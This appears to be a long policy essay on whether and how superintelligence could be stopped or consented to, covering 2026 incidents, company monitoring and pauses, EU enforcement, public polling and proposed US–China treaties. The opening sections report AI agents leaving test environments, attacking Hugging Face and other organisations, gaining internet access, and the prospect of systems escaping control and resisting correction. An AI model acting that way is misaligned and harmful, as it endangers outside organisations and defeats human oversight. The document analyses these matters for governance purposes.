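In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies left their test environments and reached real organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had accessed outside organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The analyst firm Constellation Research reports in a news item, *OpenAI*, that a postmortem of the Hugging Face attack pointed to poor visibility into what AI agents were doing. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found 19 instances in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted attacks.

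Governments have some ability to detect dangerous behaviour, and companies sometimes report their own failures. But a company sees its unreleased models first, and outsiders depend heavily on what it chooses to tell them.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would expand its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. SmarterX estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. That is a lot for a company in a race to set aside, and a sign that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But at the speeds Amodei expects of powerful AI, a system could do 5 to 50 hours of human work in those 30 minutes. Monitors may also misread what they see. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI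 safety monitoring*.

Outside evaluators now work inside two of the leading companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

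This is progress, because outsiders can now examine systems that the public has never seen. But the comparison with bank examiners goes too far, because a bank has to accept an examiner, who works for a state with power over it, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic let them in. Redactions can also remove what matters most, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Because METR works with both companies, a mistake or conflict of interest at one small nonprofit could affect what the public knows about each of them.

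### Deciding to stop

On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and an unreleased model, Astra, which it believed might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe dangers, OpenAI had committed to pausing at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

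This is the best evidence so far that a company's written safety policy can affect what it does. OpenAI made the promise before it knew what it would have to give up, and it kept at least part of that promise. Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, according to SmarterX, but the largest planned run for OpenAI's most advanced model stayed on hold.

OpenAI could also change the policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. Laws now cover some of what the policy covers, and in May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union. But under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the older policy still governs the most serious risks, including where the company's practices go further than the law. Commitments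 that go beyond the law are welcome, but the company can drop them when it chooses.

There is a dispute over who applies the policy inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to assess dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape control. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian account of the report, *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, the work went to existing teams that deal with separate dangers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) added the company's response on 18 August. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

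In both accounts somebody still does the work, but it matters whether one team does it or several. A single team can look at all of a model's dangers together and argue for a halt. Specialists in separate teams may know more about each danger, but nobody may be responsible for one that falls between their specialties. Outsiders cannot easily tell which arrangement OpenAI has, even though it is one of the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

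Anthropic faced the same kind of danger, but it published a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. It may have been right, since better safeguards are a legitimate reason to carry on. Both companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, but only one paused some of its work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, rivals who pace slow down together. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a financial reason to judge its own safeguards adequate.

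In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause began about a month after the company had announced stronger safeguards, so either these were not yet in place or they were not enough. But OpenAI's response was broader than in August, when it had paused only some training.

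In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models constantly test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, OpenAI also requires a review and a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough.

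Thirty-five seconds is fast, and any plan for governing superintelligence would need a working stop button. Noticing the problem and persuading someone to press the button take longer. That person works for the company and may have to decide on incomplete evidence while a competitor keeps going. The procedure also covers only OpenAI's own computers, so it could not recall a copy of a model that had already left them.

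### Enforcing a decision

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had stronger legal powers over these companies since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models...* For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. A board would take a fine of that size seriously, but it might still not give up a technology it expects to be worth trillions.

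By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission had thus taken more than ten weeks after receiving its powers to ask these questions, and four months to reach the point of opening a case. Careful investigations take time, and the Commission was using these powers for the first time. But METR's time horizon also doubles in about four months, so a regulator that needs that long to open a case will often be investigating a model the company has already replaced.

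It may also lack authority over the most dangerous stage. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Even if they are wrong, keeping a model off the European market could not physically stop a training run in California, though the threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to be careful.

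The Commission can demand answers and impose penalties, and the companies can halt their own systems, but in none of these episodes did a public authority order a halt and make a company obey. A government might still be able to do this. The US government has ample means to coerce companies on its territory, but officials would need to know about the danger in time, have clear legal authority to act, and be willing to slow a national champion that they expect to help them beat China. For incidents that cross borders, rival governments would also need a way to talk to each other.

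### Absorbing the damage

Societies do recover from technological accidents. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media. Gandhi and colleagues put the cost at more than A$1 billion. Institutions coped because engineers could find the fault and the software did not resist being fixed. The targets of the 2026 incidents also had some defences. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This example supports keeping capable AI widely available, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, so that potential victims do not depend on the companies whose systems attack them.

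An attack on hospitals or power grids would be much harder to absorb, and Australia's results suggest that even rich countries have neglected basic protections. These gaps are among the easiest to close. Patching government computers and training hospital staff would be useful even if nobody ever built superintelligence, and neither requires a treaty. But these measures would do little against a system that could keep finding new ways to do harm while resisting every attempt to correct it.

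As of late 2026, companies can detect some dangerous behaviour and stop their own systems quickly once someone gives the order. Outside evaluators can check part of this work, on terms the companies set, and the EU can punish failures afterwards. No public authority has shown that it can notice a dangerous system during development, decide to stop it and enforce that decision before harm occurs. Preparations for accidents and misuse are uneven, and they rely on people still being in control when recovery begins.

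## What public consent would require

The best-known demand for public consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. Under these terms, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was safe.

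In 2023 the institute had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The newer statement sets no date and does not cover other kinds of AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusually mixed group of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the statement is a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

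Published counts of the signatures conflict. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch. The statement's own site at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 in its list of open letters. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a figure of over 133,000, which may come from the institute. The discrepancy matters little for the question of consent, because even the highest count is about one person in 60,000 worldwide and people who sign petitions are self-selected.

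### What would count as consent

The statement does not define public buy-in or say how much of it would be enough. There are at least five ways to seek it:

| Form of consent | Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | The people a pollster happens to sample | Answers bind nobody and depend on the wording |
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Voters choose them mostly for other reasons |
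| Referendum | The voters of one country | A yes or no vote on a technology that few voters have studied |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen to resemble the population, after hearing evidence | Everyone else has not heard the evidence |
| Agreement across humanity | Everyone at risk, or their governments | No institution can collect it, and many governments do not answer to their people |

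The first four would normally take place within one country, but the danger would extend beyond it. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so a vote in the United States could not give consent for the rest. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, objects that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States, China or both kept most of the benefits. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were needed.

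People would also need to know what they were agreeing to. A company might ask the public what values its AI should follow without asking whether to build it. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models, and in 2023 it experimented with one based on public input. Rost cites research showing that constitutions written by the public can guide an AI's behaviour as well as those written by experts. Abiri (2026) replies in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization", and wants public institutions to hold the authority. Even his proposal, in which citizens help draft the constitutions, mainly concerns how an AI should behave once somebody has decided to build it.

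Unlike a patient, who can usually withdraw consent to treatment, a society might be unable to withdraw its consent to superintelligence. Rost examines what would happen if such a system did part of the work of government. Under theories of legitimate authority, citizens should be able to follow the reasons for a decision, contest it, or at least judge the record of whoever made it. People might be unable to do any of these with a system that far outthought them. So a society that agreed to build superintelligence should also decide beforehand what powers the system may have and who can take them away.

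Developers also have an interest in winning the public over. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI". Support won mainly by the people who want to build the system would be poor evidence of informed consent, even if their advertising is legal and sincere. This would be true even before anyone had a super-persuader of the kind Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

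### Whether building without consent wrongs people

Suppose a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that this driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. Häggström admits that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. But far more lives are at stake, and he thinks that, on balance, the differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

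Häggström asks for collective, democratic consent to serious AI risks. He doubts that requiring informed consent from every person put at risk, as medicine does, works for large projects. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would end. If individuals had no veto, some would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he judged that neither condition held.

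Voters would also have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that humanity faces other dangers anyway, and AI might help with them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th. Consent would therefore have to cover a whole programme of development, with a limit on the total risk. For now, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI developers are setting these limits themselves, without democratic deliberation.

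A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised the main historical objection by asking whether any technology ever had scientific consensus and public buy-in before people built it. Fire, the printing press, cars, mobile phones and the atomic bomb did not. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead without anyone asking the public.

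Societies have sometimes demanded consent, though. Drug companies need approval before they can sell a new medicine. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never operated. The objection is persuasive against requiring prior consent for every invention, but much weaker against requiring it for technologies that might kill everyone. People could correct their mistakes with cars and printing presses after seeing the damage, which would be impossible if a technology had killed everyone.

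People disagree about what consent to require largely because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and says developers must show that it is small. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to ask for more than ordinary legislation. A decision not to build superintelligence would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as patients hoping for a cure, so majority rule cannot give everyone a choice, whichever way the vote goes.

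### What the polls asked

Most polls on AI ask about the technology in general, but two by the firm Bryson Gillette asked directly about superintelligence. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on 2,000 US adults, surveyed for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters a year later.

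Two other polls covered the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives survey results from 17 to 23 February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the AP-NORC Center's interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Quinnipiac University Poll gave US adults four options for what AI companies should do and released the results on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

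| Poll | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | How to develop "superhuman AI" | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI | 64% too quick, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
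| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What US companies should do about the pace | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The two 64% figures match by coincidence. In the 2025 poll, 64% of people wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is safe or banned altogether, while in the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI in general is moving too fast, and many of them might still oppose a ban.

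The 2025 figure also combines two groups. About 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would accept it after proof of safety. Hardin reports that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the opposition, because Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in" to continued development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous. The 5% probably includes only people who gave the most permissive answer.

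Before answering, respondents to a 2025 survey read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. People need some explanation of an unfamiliar subject, but the explanation can shape their answers. Also in 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 adults about AI more broadly and found mixed views of its risks and benefits.

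The answers a poll offers matter at least as much. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, only 30% wanted to stop. Part of the difference from the 2025 poll comes from the subject, since "powerful AI systems" need not be superintelligent. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever they were offered. The institute is an advocacy group, but its finding fits the others, so people who choose a halt in one poll might choose regulation if another poll offered it.

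Worry about AI persists across different question wordings. Nearly the same share of people called the pace of AI too quick in Pew's poll, which let them say they were not sure, as in AP-NORC's, whose published answers include no such group. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Most voters still preferred caution when the question mentioned China. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that about eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

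It is harder to tell how much people care. Only about half of the adults in the 2025 poll had thought with some frequency about AI's long-term effects on society. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so even a voter who cared a lot might not know whom to vote for. People may also prefer to leave the decision to others. Respondents in 2025 most often chose scientific organisations and government regulators when asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and the companies came fourth.

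Americans' views are a poor guide to the world's. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The survey covered AI in general, and people can be excited about chatbots but afraid of superintelligence. Still, a worldwide vote might go differently from an American one.

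### What voters and legislators have done

Americans have had more say over the data centres that run AI than over AI itself. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

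Unlike a poll, these votes had consequences, but most of the opposition had little to do with superintelligence. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports similar reasons from a March Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. A company could satisfy many of these people by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else. If enough towns refuse, AI development may slow down, but as a side effect of decisions about local concerns such as bills and water.

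National legislation has lagged behind public opinion. Mousicos reported just before the midterms that the United States had passed no federal AI law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of AI. The EU's AI Act came from elected institutions and gives regulators real powers, but it sets rules for developers without giving Europeans a say in whether anyone should build superintelligence.

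Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, as Rost notes. A debate can bring the subject to ministers' attention, but it doesn't change the law. Members of the Lords are unelected, so even a vote there would have been weak evidence of public consent.

### What people think after hearing the arguments

Citizens' assemblies and similar forums try to find out what people would think if they knew more. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, which organised it with the University of Geneva, surveyed 734 residents, and an assembly of 40 citizens produced 20 proposals on the role of AI in society, a much broader question than whether to build superintelligence. In Scotland, a report from a day-long event in spring 2026 recommended a citizens'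 assembly on AI, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

The University of Maryland used a cheaper method that reaches more people. In July and August 2025 it gave 1,202 American adults a briefing on proposals about AI, with the strongest arguments for and against, before asking what they thought. Experts from each side had checked the material. After reading the arguments, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

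The survey on autonomous weapons suggests that public support for strict international limits on AI can survive exposure to opposing arguments, although autonomous weapons are easier to picture than superintelligence and banning them would not deny anyone new medicines. Researchers could run the same exercise on superintelligence without new institutions, asking participants for their views before and after they read about the possible cures, the danger of losing to China, and the risk of extinction.

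### Whether the conditions amount to a permanent ban

Critics of the statement suspect that its conditions could never be met. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected most to waiting until superintelligence is proven safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Sriram Krishnan, Trump's AI adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an article in the magazine Mindplex, called the proposed ban potentially dangerous.

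Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it more narrowly, as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence. On that reading, anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should expect the rule to change little for years. That was more reassuring in October 2025 than it is now. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether the rule would already forbid building one.

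The scientific condition is harder to satisfy than the public one. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. If "consensus that it will be done safely" means near-certainty, the prohibition could last indefinitely. Public buy-in looks more attainable because, in the 2025 poll, the 34% who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety, together with the ambiguous and "bought in" respondents, make up about two thirds of adults. They might change their minds when the time came, but the poll gives little reason to think that the public would refuse forever.

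Ball also argued that enforcing a prohibition would require a global body with enormous power, which would itself be dangerous. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Both have a point. The public can reasonably state an aim before experts have worked out the means, but it cannot give informed consent to a prohibition without knowing what enforcement would involve.

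Critics also warn that a country that waited for public consent would lose the lead to one that did not. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of American adults thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competition with China, but 59% of respondents in the 2025 poll called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. If American voters refused superintelligence and China went ahead, Americans would still face the danger of a Chinese system escaping control, and would have no say in how China built it.

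## What rival powers would have to agree

The United States and China would each risk less by refusing superintelligence if the other refused it too. In the race models, whether a joint refusal serves each government's interest depends on how much more it fears catastrophe than defeat. Even if both governments wanted restraint, they would still have to agree on what to limit, how to measure it, who inspects, how to treat violators and countries that don't join, and when the limits end.

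The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from MIRI, the nonprofit Muehlhauser once led. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. This would put into practice the kind of prohibition the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence building.

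### What to limit

AI improves when developers use more computing power and when they find better algorithms, and the draft restricts both. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time 16 H100 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
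| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than four years |

The largest group of AI chips that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility is sixteen Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column assumes that these chips run at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in total.

The ceiling is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 again, although people could go on using it. That model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues prefer a low ceiling because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous system.

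Better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run small enough to escape monitoring could achieve what now takes 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance general AI or make cheating harder to detect, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they point out that a limit on computing power alone would eventually have to cover home computers.

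Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That small number was more reassuring when people did nearly all the research. They acknowledge that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that an agreement signed in 2027 might need such controls from the start.

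### How to check, and who does it

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can monitor ideas, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that come from a few suppliers. Under the draft, governments would first find existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spying and inspections of suspicious sites. They would then track each new chip from the factory. Finally, inspectors with continuing physical access would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features built into the chips might later make some visits unnecessary.

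Finding the old chips matters even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. A hundred secret groups of 16 H100s could together reach the ceiling in about two weeks if their owners could link them efficiently, which would be difficult.

Ben Harack and colleagues examined whether states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Even assuming that states would make exceptional efforts to cheat, they concluded that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware and software would be enough for some agreements, while others would need investment first.

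*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If each check had only a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, the six together would have an 88% chance. But some of the devices do not exist yet, and a state that hid an entire data centre would defeat every check on its chips. That would leave the checks that rely on people, which are likely to work better in an open society than in a police state.

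The draft would give the United States and China the first seats on an Executive Council and support each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance. This is sensible because neither would rely on a neutral agency's word for its security. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent, with American inspectors living beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside an American plant in Utah. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to disguise than a laboratory, but inspectors inside it might learn commercial or military secrets, and each government would have to accept that risk.

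### Cheats, outsiders and the end of the agreement

The coalition would respond to a country caught breaking the rules with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could go on to "other means" of disrupting its AI work. These might stop a small state. If China or the United States broke the rules, almost anything the other members did in response would hurt them badly too, and the main penalty would be that everyone else started racing again.

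Countries outside the coalition matter because they could catch up while the leaders hold back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, and offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses.

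A member might also withdraw from the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Because the MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that withdrew could start a large training run almost at once, a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use.

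The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Each one makes the eventual transition safer but also makes the agreement harder to sustain, because a government that thinks its rivals will never be satisfied has a reason to leave early.

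### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that needs much less trust, because no state would have to let inspectors in. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the attempt, and that the rival would hold back because it expected this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. An attacker could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, and as a last resort bomb data centres.

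Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would deter rivals. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies could miss a breakthrough or wrongly report one. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, on whatever evidence is available. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence. If spies would detect this 80% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close, about seven in ten alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that were not close to superintelligence, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

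The sabotage might also fail because, according to the RAND essay on stability, each superpower has too many AI sites for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. After a cyberattack, the victim could spread its chips among more sites or move them underground, which would make the next attack harder and more violent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could reduce some of these problems by agreeing on an order of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. These are sensible precautions, but deterrence by sabotage would still depend on a shared idea of what is forbidden and a way to see whether anyone is doing it, which are also the hardest parts of a treaty. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

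### A failure: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. A committee under Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had proposed the idea in an earlier report. They saw that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national plant from a military one. If only the authority were allowed to run such plants, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation.

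Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto in a body where the Americans could usually count on a majority. On 1 July, about two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

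Different wording might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. But any AI treaty would raise the same dispute over who moves first. It should be easier to settle this time, because China's models are only months behind America's and the two countries could stop on the same day. Each government could still see itself as the loser, because a freeze would preserve America's advantage in chips but deny it the chance to extend its lead.

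The insight about dangerous plants applies well to chips. Under the 16-chip rule, an inspector who finds a thousand unregistered chips does not have to work out what they were for. However, the same chips can do more as algorithms improve, while uranium's explosive power stays the same. A country can also copy a trained model in a way that it cannot copy a bomb.

### A success: the Montreal Protocol

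In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They planned to freeze CFC consumption, then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990, as the evidence and the substitutes improved, they agreed to a complete phase-out. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and the parties have since eliminated nearly all production and use of the chemicals it originally covered.

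Several features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an AI treaty. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, so an outsider lost suppliers and customers. Export controls on chips could have the same effect. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every parliament having to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds vote. An AI treaty would need a process at least as quick, since a ceiling on computing operations would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep pace with the past rate of improvement in algorithms.

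Cheating on a CFC ban leaves evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Training an AI model leaves no chemical trace, so governments would have to build ways to detect it themselves.

The Montreal Protocol differs most from an agreement on superintelligence in what countries had to give up. Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs, and no government thought that the last country still making refrigerators with them would dominate the world. If leaders believe that the last country still developing superintelligence would dominate, trade penalties and subsidies will be too small to keep them in an agreement. The protocol is a good guide to how an agreement could grow once the main powers want one, but it gives little reason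 to think they will.

### What the United States and China have done

News reports on the 2026 talks between the United States and China can be misread because the White House now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump prefers the term and that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore no evidence that anyone discussed machines that far exceed the best humans.

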